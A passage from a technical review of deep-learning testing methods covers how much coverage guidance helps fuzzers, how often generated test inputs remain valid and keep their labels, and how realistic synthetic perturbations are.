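Their most useful experiment separates the effect of coverage from the effect of failure. They ran DeepHunter's transformations on the training pictures and kept only variants that the network misclassified. They sorted these failures by whether they raised coverage, retrained the network on one group or the other, and repeated the process with the retrained network. If the failures that raise coverage are more valuable, retraining on them should produce better networks.

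Coverage-raising examples were not measurably more effective for retraining the network. On 11 measures of quality, including how often attacks fooled the retrained network, the differences had p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two groups were equivalent, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Yang and colleagues conclude that coverage-raising examples offer no advantage. The p-values don't rule out a small benefit, especially as two of them are only 0.079, and the paper doesn't give the sizes of the differences. But a tester needs a noticeable benefit to justify the work of measuring coverage.

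Yang and colleagues also split DeepHunter into two versions, both of which kept the coverage guidance. One could only change contrast, brightness and individual pixel values or add noise. The other could only translate, scale, shear, rotate and blur. They call the first group of transformations differentiable, meaning that a gradient attack could use it, and the second non-differentiable. These names are imprecise, since a blur is a fixed weighted sum of pixels and Engstrom and colleagues followed gradients through rotations. In effect, the split is between pixel-value changes and affine changes plus blur.

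They expected the pixel-value version to find more failures because they thought transformations such as rotation were limiting DeepHunter. The two versions' misclassification rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.45). Both gradient attacks produced significantly higher rates than the coverage-guided methods (p < 0.001).

That second result is weak evidence about the value of coverage, because only the attacks searched for the most damaging change. It also doesn't make DeepHunter redundant, because the two approaches expose different weaknesses. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks to resist the gradient attacks, the networks became worse at handling DeepHunter's pictures (p = 0.024). The problem remained even when DeepHunter was limited to pixel-value changes. The transformations themselves could explain why the weaknesses differ, whether or not coverage guided the choice among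 them.

### A criterion for whole layers

Supporters of coverage can reply that these studies tested poor measures. Yuan and colleagues took this view in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023). They set out eight requirements for a good coverage criterion and argued that earlier criteria failed them, mainly because those criteria divide each neuron's output into arbitrary sections and treat neurons as independent. Their replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a whole layer's outputs spread and needs no threshold.

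NLC starts from the covariances of a layer's neurons, which describe how much each neuron's output varies and how far pairs of neurons vary together. For a network whose layer l has $m_l$ neurons, it is

$$NLC = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |cov(n_i, n_j)|$$

A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. If a layer has two neurons with a variance of 4 each and a covariance of 2 between them, its NLC is (4 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3. If the two neurons were unrelated, the NLC would be 2. A new test that produces an unusual combination of outputs raises NLC even when no single output is extreme. Threshold-based criteria would miss such a test.

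In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) accept that NLC outperformed other criteria in its designers' experiments, but they dispute the criterion and some of those experiments.

Adding a test should never reduce coverage, but it can reduce NLC. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers handled this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the ±5 tests come first, NLC rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If the ±10 tests come first, it reaches 100 and stays there.

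Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure how much the order of inputs affects NLC. The lowest NLC value was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below on ImageNet. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total for every network, so NLC mostly describes that layer, although it is meant to describe all of them. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

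Adding up the covariances loses information too. Suppose one layer of three neurons has a covariance of 1 between the first and second and between the second and third, while another has a covariance of 2 between the first and third, with all other covariances zero. If all the variances are equal, both layers get the same NLC. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which distinguishes the two layers, but concede that it would not solve the other problems. The determinant would also be zero for any layer with at least as many neurons as there are tests, so it could not be used early in a search on a large network.

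**Objections to the experiments.** NLC's designers chose in advance how certain test sets should rank, then judged coverage criteria by whether they produced that ranking. For example, the designers expected 10,000 ordinary test pictures to get higher coverage than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 pictures, because the ordinary ones are more diverse. They expected adversarial pictures to get higher coverage than ordinary ones, because adversarial pictures reveal more faults. They also expected ordinary pictures to get higher coverage than 1,000 pictures that an attack had altered without changing the network's answer.

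Kim and colleagues reply that coverage differs from both diversity and the ability to reveal faults. A test set of only rare cases may expose many faults and still leave most of the network's normal behaviour untested. They also produced a counterexample to the last ranking. In 101 copies of a network with deliberate training faults, the ordinary pictures detected 44 of the faults and the altered ones 46. This difference is too small to show that altered pictures are better, but it is enough to make the opposite ranking unsafe as a standard.

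The objections to the criterion matter less for choosing transformations than they might seem to, because a search needs a signal that a variant is new but doesn't need a maximum or a stable total. Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could be useful for this, apart from the problem that its values can fall. They also exclude from their criticism the experiment in which NLC guided the mutation of inputs, which they call "straightforward and properly-designed". They say its purpose was to compare NLC with other criteria, and a criterion can do better than the others without improving on random choice.

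### Eighty-four guided searches

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) asked which form of guidance gives the best results for the computation it requires. They combined seven coverage criteria with three ways of choosing seeds and ran each combination on four image datasets: MNIST, house numbers, German traffic signs and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each of the 84 searches ran for up to 15,000 rounds and started from every test picture that the network classified correctly. The transformations included brightness, contrast, fog, rain and blur.

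Three of the seven criteria were the familiar neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage. The other four use only the network's final layer and measure how unusual its response to a picture is compared with its responses in training. The simplest, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), measures the distance between the response and the average training response for the correct class. A search guided by LSCD keeps a variant if this distance is larger for the variant than for the picture it came from.

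On average, searches guided by LSCD took about 128 minutes per dataset, and those guided by neuron coverage took about 19 hours. Searches guided by k-multisection coverage took more than two days because the program had to check 1,500 sections for every neuron. The results differed much less than the running times. The table shows the CIFAR-100 searches, with coverage measured on the failures that each search found.

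| Guiding criterion | Time | Neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test pictures | | 44.9% | 61.9% |
| Neuron | 40 hours | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| k-multisection | 156 hours | 63.7% | 75.8% |
| LSCD | 2 hours | 66.2% | 79.8% |

The search guided by neuron coverage achieved less neuron coverage than the one guided by LSCD. On all four datasets, it ranked last or second to last among the seven searches on this measure. Vekariya and colleagues present this as an advantage of the criteria that take less computation, but it also casts doubt on whether neuron coverage guided the search at all.

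The rules for keeping variants may explain the pattern. A search guided by neuron coverage soon runs out of new neurons to activate, which keeps its chains of variants short, as happened to DeepHunter on ResNet-20. LSCD compares each variant with its own parent, so variants can keep qualifying if each is a little further from the training data than the last. The LSCD search would then build longer chains, and heavily altered pictures activate more neurons. A random search that kept variants equally often might do the same, but all 84 searches used coverage, so the experiment did not test this.

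The way a search chose its seeds made a clearer difference. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of seeds that led to at least one failure. TensorFuzz's method, which mostly returns to recently added pictures, reached 7%. DeepHunter's, which favours pictures it has used less, reached 65%. Their own method, Equalized Sampling, moves on from a seed once the search has altered its descendants about 100 times, and reached 78%. The raw number of failures would not have shown this difference, because one seed can lead to many failures. On CIFAR-100 alone they collected 923,289, about 125 for every available seed.

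They then retrained the networks on failures found under one criterion and tested them on failures found under others. Accuracy rose from an average of 2.8% to 80.4%, with little difference between criteria. The starting figure is low because the original networks got these pictures wrong. The rise is also weaker evidence of improvement under new conditions than it seems, because the training and test failures came from the same seeds and transformations.

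Seed choice mattered here as well. Retraining on TensorFuzz's failures lowered accuracy on the original test pictures by 21 percentage points on average, and by 43 on CIFAR-100. With Equalized Sampling, average accuracy hardly changed, and on CIFAR-100 it rose by 3.4 points. The original test pictures were also the seeds, so they are not the independent check that Vekariya and colleagues take them to be. The networks had trained on altered copies of these pictures with the correct labels, which probably raised their scores. Accuracy on new pictures could be lower. That weakness affects all three methods, so it does not explain why retraining on TensorFuzz's failures gave so much worse results.

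### Transformer language models

The networks so far are mostly convolutional and small. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage on transformers that process text, from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA (7 billion). It could not include the largest commercial models because their internal values are not public.

One study started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. In one set, small changes such as "Htow" for "How" left the model's answer unchanged. In the other, similar changes made by an attack, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", led to a wrong answer. The study added each set to the originals and measured how much coverage rose. Comparing the two increases separates the effect of an error from the effect of any new input, which earlier studies had often mixed together.

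The table gives the rise in percentage points for boundary coverage and for neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75.

| Type of model | Boundary: harmless changes | Boundary: errors | Neuron: harmless changes | Neuron: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 21.6 | 22.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Encoder-only | 19.3 | 19.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Encoder-decoder | 20.8 | 19.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Averaged over all criteria and models, errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than harmless changes did. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors, but very weakly. In a guided search, a variant that raises coverage is therefore new to the model but not much closer to a failure. However, Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the words in a text, so an extreme response to one misspelt word could disappear in the average.

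NLC did worst. For the classification models, its value fell whenever Ren and colleagues added the erroneous texts, as one would expect from Kim and colleagues' example with four outputs. The version of NLC that ignores such falls rose in some cases but not others.

Coverage was better at detecting variety. In 26 of 33 cases it was higher for 5,000 different texts than for sets made by altering a small part of them, and in 30 of 33 it was higher for sets with two classes than for sets with one. Kim and colleagues reject the kind of ranking used in the first comparison. The second comparison is safer, but a tester who knows the labels can count the classes without measuring coverage.

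Ren and colleagues also compared text generation with and without coverage guidance, a comparison that FuzzInsight lacks. Guidance slightly increased the number of adversarial texts, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. The computation needed to measure coverage on a large model could easily outweigh either gain, and Ren and colleagues advise comparing the two before using guidance. The result is only indirect evidence for transformer-based speech recognisers, where a change of pitch or speed alters the whole input instead of a word or two.

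### Choosing transformations in practice

Testers have little reason to start with coverage guidance. Random transformations within sensible limits need no access to the model's internals, and they provide a baseline for judging more elaborate methods. Testers should spread the search across the seeds and cap the number of variants made from each, because the choice of seeds made a larger measured difference than the choice of coverage criterion. If single transformations find too few failures, testers can transform a random share of the passing variants again.

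Coverage guidance is worth trying when the tester already has access to the network and has time for two short runs, one guided and one unguided. Both runs should use the same seeds, limits and hours, and the tester should compare how many seeds in each run led to a failure that a person has confirmed. For images, a final-layer criterion that takes little compute is the better choice for the guided run, because the criteria that take more compute added little. If the guided run doesn't do clearly better, testing more seeds is a better use of the time.

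A gradient attack is more effective than coverage guidance for finding the worst small pixel change. Engstrom and colleagues' results favour trying many angles and shifts on each picture to find the worst one. If the tester wants failures for retraining, the evidence so far gives no reason to discard those that leave coverage unchanged.

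## How often generated inputs stay valid and keep their label

Some failures that a generator reports are false alarms, because the altered input is unreadable or no longer has its seed's label. In 2022, Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happened for five generators, with 220 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

Two of the five generators change pixels. DeepXplore lightens or darkens the picture or covers parts of it, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Both look for changes that increase neuron coverage. Riccio and Tonella adapted DeepXplore to test one network instead of comparing several.

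Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative models, which are networks that turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Sinvad adds a random amount to one number in the list, and Feature Perturbations alters the outputs of the model's first layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the points that control its curves, and turns the result back into pixels.

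The study used MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. All except DeepJanus, which could not run on ImageNet, also produced 20 there. Every digit image was supposed to show a 5, and every ImageNet image a pizza.

Two people looked at each image. For digits, they chose a digit from 0 to 9 or said that the image wasn't a digit. For ImageNet, they chose pizza, the network's answer, another real-world object, or no real-world object. The study dropped images if the two disagreed about whether they were valid.

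In the table, "valid" is the share of the remaining images that people could assign to a class. "Kept label" is the share of valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza. Multiplying the two gives the share of reported failures that were true failures.

| Task | Generator | Assessors agreed | Valid | Kept label | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93% | 81% | 92% | 75% |
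| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 96% | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 68% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 73% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| House numbers | Sinvad | 74% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
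| House numbers | DeepJanus | 76% | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 50% | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most images were valid, but many no longer matched their original label. On house numbers, only 38% of valid images kept their label, averaged over the five generators. Sinvad's house numbers mostly looked genuine, but people usually read them as a digit other than 5. A search that changes a latent vector until the classifier stops predicting 5 can succeed by producing a clear 1, which the classifier labels correctly. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Feature Perturbations did better because, unlike Sinvad, it keeps the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training.

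The most surprising result is for DLFuzz, which adds only faint noise: 99% of its failures on MNIST were true failures, but only 48% were on house numbers. House-number pictures are small and blurry, and some include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may have found some of the seeds hard to read even without the noise. The study gives no human labels for the unaltered seeds, so its results can't separate the effect of the noise from the quality of the seeds.

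Dropping the images that assessors disagreed on makes the share of true failures more uncertain. They disagreed on 27 of DLFuzz's 100 house numbers, and about 35 of the other 73 were true failures. The share for all 100 could therefore be anywhere from about 35%, if none of the 27 were true failures, to about 62%, if all of them were. The lower part of that range seems more likely, since people tend to disagree about images that are hard to read.

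The results also depend on the chosen class. A 5 can look like a 6 or a 3 after a small change to its curves, whereas a pizza fills much of the picture and resembles few of the other classes. The ImageNet samples are also very small, particularly Sinvad's, where the 50% is five images out of ten.

### Why false alarms collect among the failures

The networks had already misclassified every image in this study, which partly explains the low scores. A variant whose correct label has changed is much more likely to be reported as a failure than one that kept its label, because even a perfect model's prediction will differ from the old label.

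Suppose a generator makes 1,000 variants and 980 of them keep their label. The model gets 3% of those 980 wrong, or 29 true failures. It also changes its answer on 18 of the 20 variants that lost their label. The test reports 47 failures, of which 18, or 38%, are false alarms, even though 98% of the variants kept their label.

As the model improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the reported failures. If the model gets only 1% of the intact variants wrong, there are 10 true failures and still 18 false alarms. A tester therefore can't work out what share of the reported failures are real just from the share of all variants that keep their label.

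### Automatic validators

Having people check inputs is slow and expensive, so some researchers use a validator, a program that estimates whether an input is valid. The 2022 study tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle, both built on a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder compresses a picture into a short latent vector, and its decoder tries to rebuild the picture from that vector. A VAE trained on ordinary digits rebuilds them well and unfamiliar pictures badly. The validator rejects a picture if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

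The two validators set this threshold differently. SelfOracle, designed for self-driving cars, fits a curve to the errors on the training pictures and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of ordinary pictures should have errors above it. Riccio and Tonella chose a share of 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduced DAIV. Its decoder gives a mean and a variance for each pixel, from which DAIV calculates how probable the original picture is. To set the threshold, the tester also needs a collection of pictures that are certainly invalid, such as photographs of clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the value that best separates them from the valid pictures. On MNIST the error rates were only 0.3% and 1.4%, but telling digits from clothing is much easier than telling whether a digit is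 readable.

On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images in the 2022 study. Adding up the study's counts over all generators and tasks shows what kinds of mistake they made:

| Validator's decision | People: valid | People: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV accepts | 603 | 55 |
| DAIV rejects | 216 | 40 |
| SelfOracle accepts | 712 | 66 |
| SelfOracle rejects | 107 | 29 |

A program that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often, about 88% of the time when averaged in the same way, because most of the images were valid. Riccio and Tonella still call the lower agreement they measured a good match. Of the 256 images that DAIV rejected, people considered only 40 invalid. All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections came from one batch, DeepJanus's house numbers, in which it rejected 75 of 76 images. The images in that batch were black-and-white outlines, unlike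 anything in the training photographs, and people could read 46 of the 75 that SelfOracle rejected.

The validators wrongly rejected many MNIST digits because of their backgrounds. MNIST backgrounds are black, so a slightly grey one differs from the images the VAE was trained on, even though people can still read the digit. DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 digits, all of which people could read. SelfOracle accepted all 99, but on DeepXplore's digits it rejected 60 of the 75 valid images and accepted all 18 invalid ones. Some of DeepXplore's images had turned almost entirely white or black, and a nearly blank image is probably easy to reconstruct.

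On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including those in which Sinvad had combined bits of texture that formed no recognisable object. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to reconstruct almost any local detail, whether or not the details together form an object such as a pizza.

Neither validator checks the label. A 5 that has become a clear 6 looks like an ordinary training image, so a validator will probably accept it. *XMutant* (2025), which presents a newer generator, uses SelfOracle because of its reported agreement with people, but also has people check the images for validity and label preservation.

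A validator does better if it compares each variant with its seed and refers uncertain cases to a person. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 measures of the difference between the two images, including a VAE's error and the Visual Information Fidelity that Hu and colleagues used. A small classifier is trained on labelled pairs to predict from these measures whether a variant is valid. When its confidence is low, a person labels the pair, and the classifier learns from that label.

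This method reached 96% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 photographs, but people had to label 49% of the pairs. The experiment counted their labels as correct, so all the mistakes were in the other 51%, where accuracy was about 92%. People had to label 82% of the pairs for overall accuracy to reach 99%. On photographs of power-grid equipment, the method reached 96% with people labelling only about a fifth of the pairs.

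The power-grid photographs also show why some labels need an expert to check them. To test a fault detector under Canadian weather, a company used a generative model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs from South Korea. Two trained labellers first removed distorted or implausible pictures. Specialists then checked whether cracked insulators were still cracked and whether the added weather had introduced defects in sound ones. Only 54% of the pictures that remained in the dataset were valid.

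### Invalid inputs and coverage scores

Dola and colleagues built a validator, DAIV, to find out how many invalid tests coverage-guided generators produce and whether those tests distort coverage scores. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on four MNIST and four house-number networks. DAIV rejected 42% of the tests on average and all of DeepConcolic's.

In one example, 100 valid DeepXplore images activated 36 of the 52 neurons (69%) in a small digit network, and adding 100 invalid images raised the total to 42 (81%). In an ordinary program, an invalid input mostly runs the error-handling code. A network has no separate part for handling errors, so the neurons that invalid images activate also count towards coverage. A tester who aims for high coverage could therefore collect unreadable images.

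Dola and colleagues compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests for all eight networks, three tools and four coverage criteria. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones. That figure includes DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare, so its invalid tests automatically counted as covering at least as much. Without DeepConcolic, the share is just under 60%.

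These numbers depend entirely on the validator, because nobody looked at the images. The later human study suggests that the 42% is too high, since people could read every DLFuzz digit that DAIV rejected. Dola and colleagues did show that images unlike the training data often raise coverage. Some of those images are unreadable and others are useful tests, and neither the coverage score nor the validator can reliably separate the two.

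They also added the validator's score to DeepXplore's objective to keep the search close to the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on images of house numbers. The same validator guided the search and decided which tests were valid, so the gain might be smaller if people judged validity.

### Newer generative models

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the human check with 364 assessors and three kinds of generative model: the VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. In a GAN, one network learns to produce pictures that another can't distinguish from real ones. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, following a written description of the picture.

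The same search ran on all three models, starting with 100 latent vectors for each and keeping those whose images the classifier labelled correctly. It then changed each vector, favouring changes that lowered the classifier's confidence in the expected class, and stopped at the first misclassification. The table shows how many of the misclassified images kept their label and were judged valid by both assessors, for the larger of two step sizes.

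| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

These percentages are not directly comparable with those from the 2022 study, because Maryam and colleagues included images on which assessors disagreed in the total, where they count against the generator. Even so, in 11 of the 15 cases, most of the reported failures were not confirmed as true failures, and house numbers again had the worst results.

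The diffusion model was much better than the others on CIFAR-10 and produced the most true failures in both ImageNet tasks. The paper reports that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many CIFAR-10 labels as the GAN, but the paper's counts are 37 and 5, a factor of about seven. The VAE's high percentages on ImageNet come from very few images, because the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 starting teddy bears. The diffusion model's result was 86% for pizza but 53% for teddy bear, so a study with one class per task can miss large differences between classes.

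Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make inputs less likely to stay valid or keep their label. This holds for the results as a whole, but the diffusion model on house numbers is an exception, with true failures falling from 15 of 66 with small steps to 4 of 95 with large ones.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tries to keep generated images closer to typical ones with a setting called ψ, where 1 means no restriction and lower values mean a stronger one. Assessors saw misclassified images without knowing how each was made and judged validity and label together by answering whether the image was a valid example of its class. On MNIST, they accepted 11 of 25 images (44%) without the restriction and 80% at ψ = 0.6, the best value. With only 25 images, the true rate behind the 44% could easily be anywhere between 27% and 63%. On CIFAR-10,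 acceptance fell slightly when ψ went from 0.6 to 0.5, so a stronger restriction isn't always better.

*DILLEMA* (2025) uses a language model and a diffusion model to alter existing pictures, and its results are far better. Crowd workers found that only 1 of 300 altered ImageNet pictures had lost its label. But the 300 came from all the altered pictures, not just those the classifier got wrong, so the share of false alarms among the failures could be higher. In driving scenes, the road remained in 99% of the pictures that people agreed on. Pedestrians remained in 85%, but that figure is based on 13 pictures.

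### Rotation, zoom and sound

None of the five generators in the 2022 study rotated, zoomed or shifted an image, and none of these studies covers sound, so their percentages don't apply directly to the operations in DeepHunter or DeepCruiser. Rotating a digit by a few degrees should change far fewer labels than redrawing it, as Sinvad does. But DLFuzz's noise also seemed harmless, and about half of the house-number failures it reported were false alarms.

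In the abstract of the 2019 version of their DeepHunter paper, Xie and colleagues report a validity ratio of "up to" 98%. This is the best case, not the average, and it covers a mix of affine and pixel-value transformations. Even at 98% validity, a large share of the failures can be false alarms, as the example of 1,000 variants showed.

Tian and colleagues (DeepTest) and Mu and Gilmer (MNIST-C), whose images also included rotations, judged for themselves whether the labels still held. Tian and colleagues put false alarms at 8.2% for DeepTest's single operations.

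The evidence is better for pixel-value transformations, because Hu and colleagues collected labels from a large crowd. Ghobari and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 part of that data to 1,574 pairs of original and altered pictures, taking the majority answer for each picture. The alterations were changes in brightness or contrast, added frost, and JPEG compression. Although people only had to decide whether each picture showed a car, they gave the altered picture the same label as the original in only 80.7% of the pairs.

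That figure is probably too pessimistic for a generator with sensible limits, because Hu and colleagues deliberately included very strong changes and showed each picture for only 200 milliseconds. On the other hand, they did not select pairs for being misclassified by a model, and doing so would have raised the share of changed labels.

There is less evidence for speech than for images. Without a listening test of DeepCruiser's variants, nobody knows how many of the failures it found came from recordings that people could not understand either. Listening tests of other altered and synthetic speech are not enough to tell, because DeepCruiser can apply up to five operations to one recording.

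### Auditing a sample of failures

Testers can measure the share of true failures for their own task in an afternoon or two. A workable procedure is:

1. Draw 100 failures at random from the complete list. The first 100 that the search found may come from a handful of seeds.
2. Mix in about 50 unaltered seeds and hide which inputs are which. If people misread the seeds too, the transformations aren't the only problem.
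3. Ask what the input shows, without revealing the expected answer or the model's. As *XMutant* does for digits, this checks validity and the label with a single question. Include the options "none of these" and "can't tell". *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports the share of "unsure" answers as a measure of its own.
4. Have two people answer for each input, and a third where they differ.
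5. Count a failure as true only if people give the input the same label as its seed. For speech, listeners can type what they hear, and their transcript has to stay within the error limit that the tester set for the recogniser.

The assessors need to know the task well enough to assign the label. Anyone can read a digit, but the power-grid pictures needed specialists.

Suppose both people confirm 74 of the 100 failures, both reject 14, and they disagree on 12. A third person confirms 6 of the 12, so 80% are true failures. Dropping the disagreements instead would have given 74 out of 88, or 84%, which makes the generator look better than it is. The number of disagreements is also worth reporting because, if nobody had resolved them, the share could be anything from 74% to 86%.

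The sample is small, so the tester should also give a confidence interval. The Wilson interval is a standard choice that also works for shares close to 0 or 1. For a sample of n failures with a share p of true ones, it is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here p = 0.8 and n = 100, so z²/n = 0.0384 and

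$$\frac{0.8 + 0.0192 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.0016 + 0.0001}}{1.0384} = 0.789 \pm 0.078$$

The share of true failures is therefore probably between 71% and 87%. If the generator reported 5,000 failures, about 3,560 to 4,330 of them are real. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes that the assessors share. Checking 400 failures instead of 100 would roughly halve the interval, to 76% to 84%.

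An overall figure can hide one bad operation. If the 100 failures include 25 each from rotation, zoom, blur and noise, a tester might find that 24 of the blurred images are true failures but only 14 of the rotated ones. The interval for 14 out of 25 runs from 37% to 73%. That is enough to show that rotation needs a closer look, but not enough to choose a new maximum angle. To choose one, the tester should draw another 100 failures from rotation alone and sort them by angle to see where the false alarms begin.

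## How closely generated inputs resemble real ones

People can correctly label many inputs that a model will never receive in use. Listeners can transcribe a sentence under faint white noise, for example, but streets don't produce that steady hiss. Traffic is mostly a low rumble, interrupted by horns, brakes and other people's voices. People also speak louder, at a higher pitch and with longer vowels beside a busy road, and adding noise to a recording made somewhere quiet doesn't reproduce these changes.

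Shifting the pitch of a recording does not make it equivalent to a recording of another speaker, even if the software leaves no audible artefacts. The pitch of women's voices is on average about 1.7 times that of men's, but their formants are only 15 to 20% higher. A shift that multiplies both by the same factor cannot match both differences, and it leaves accent, rhythm and pronunciation unchanged.

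A photograph of a chair rotated by 15 degrees still shows the same side of the chair in the same light, whereas a photographer who walks 15 degrees around the chair sees a different outline, with one leg hidden and part of the back in view.

Unrealistic tests can mislead developers about how well a model will work in use. A speech recogniser may fail under white noise but work well in traffic noise, so its developers spend time on a problem no user has. It may also pass the white-noise test but fail in traffic noise.

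### From a test failure rate to a failure rate in use

Even if every variant were realistic, the share that fails would not be the share of failures in use, because the generator doesn't know how often each condition occurs. If condition c makes up a share $p_c$ of real inputs and the model fails on a share $f_c$ of them, its failure rate in use is

$$R = \sum_c p_c f_c$$

Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of recordings in four conditions. The first three percentage columns show how often each condition occurs, and the last two show how often each of two recognisers fails in that condition.

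| Condition | Generator | Office workers | Delivery drivers | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 25% | 70% | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Light background noise | 25% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 7% |
| Street | 25% | 8% | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| Loud machinery | 25% | 2% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

On the generated inputs, recogniser A fails 21.8% of the time and B 13.5%. In the office, A fails 5.2% of the time and B 6.5%, so A is the better choice there despite its worse test result. For the drivers, A fails 27.2% of the time and B 15.7%, so B is better.

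A tester can estimate the weights by sorting a random sample of real inputs by condition. These weights correct the total only if the generated inputs in each condition are as hard as the real ones and the variants are chosen at random within each condition. A search for failures, or one that keeps variants because they raise coverage, doesn't estimate $f_c$. Searching for the worst variant can raise the failure rate many times over, as Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST results showed.

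### Photographs with synthetic and natural changes

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions to find out whether models that withstand synthetic changes also do better on new photographs. They called a change synthetic if it altered existing images, and natural if the test set contained only unmodified ones. One natural test set was ImageNetV2, which some of the same researchers had built earlier by repeating the procedure used to create the original ImageNet test set. Another was ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

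A more accurate model usually scores higher on every test set, so they had to separate robustness from general accuracy. They used 78 standard models to fit a curve β, which predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the original one. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

Suppose standard models that score 76% on ImageNet typically score 64% on ImageNetV2. A model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNetV2 then has an effective robustness of 2 points. A model that scores 80% and 67% would have none if standard models with 80% on ImageNet also typically score 67% on ImageNetV2.

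Effective robustness to corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on larger and more diverse data was the only method that helped on several natural test sets. The improvement was small, and on ImageNetV2 it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points at best.

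The study also compared neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. On one set of videos, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But when Taori and colleagues compared ResNet-50 models trained with and without this defence, the defended models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames. Their accuracy was much lower to begin with, although it fell less between frames.

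These results rule out using an average over many corruptions as a measure of general robustness, but they are less relevant to a tester who cares about one particular condition. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, and there is little reason to expect that resistance to noise would help with them. Some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than others, although training on them brought no substantial gain. DeepAugment, which alters training images synthetically, was an exception among the training methods. Combined with another augmentation method, it gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A year later, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise found that some selections of corruptions predict natural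 robustness much better than others.

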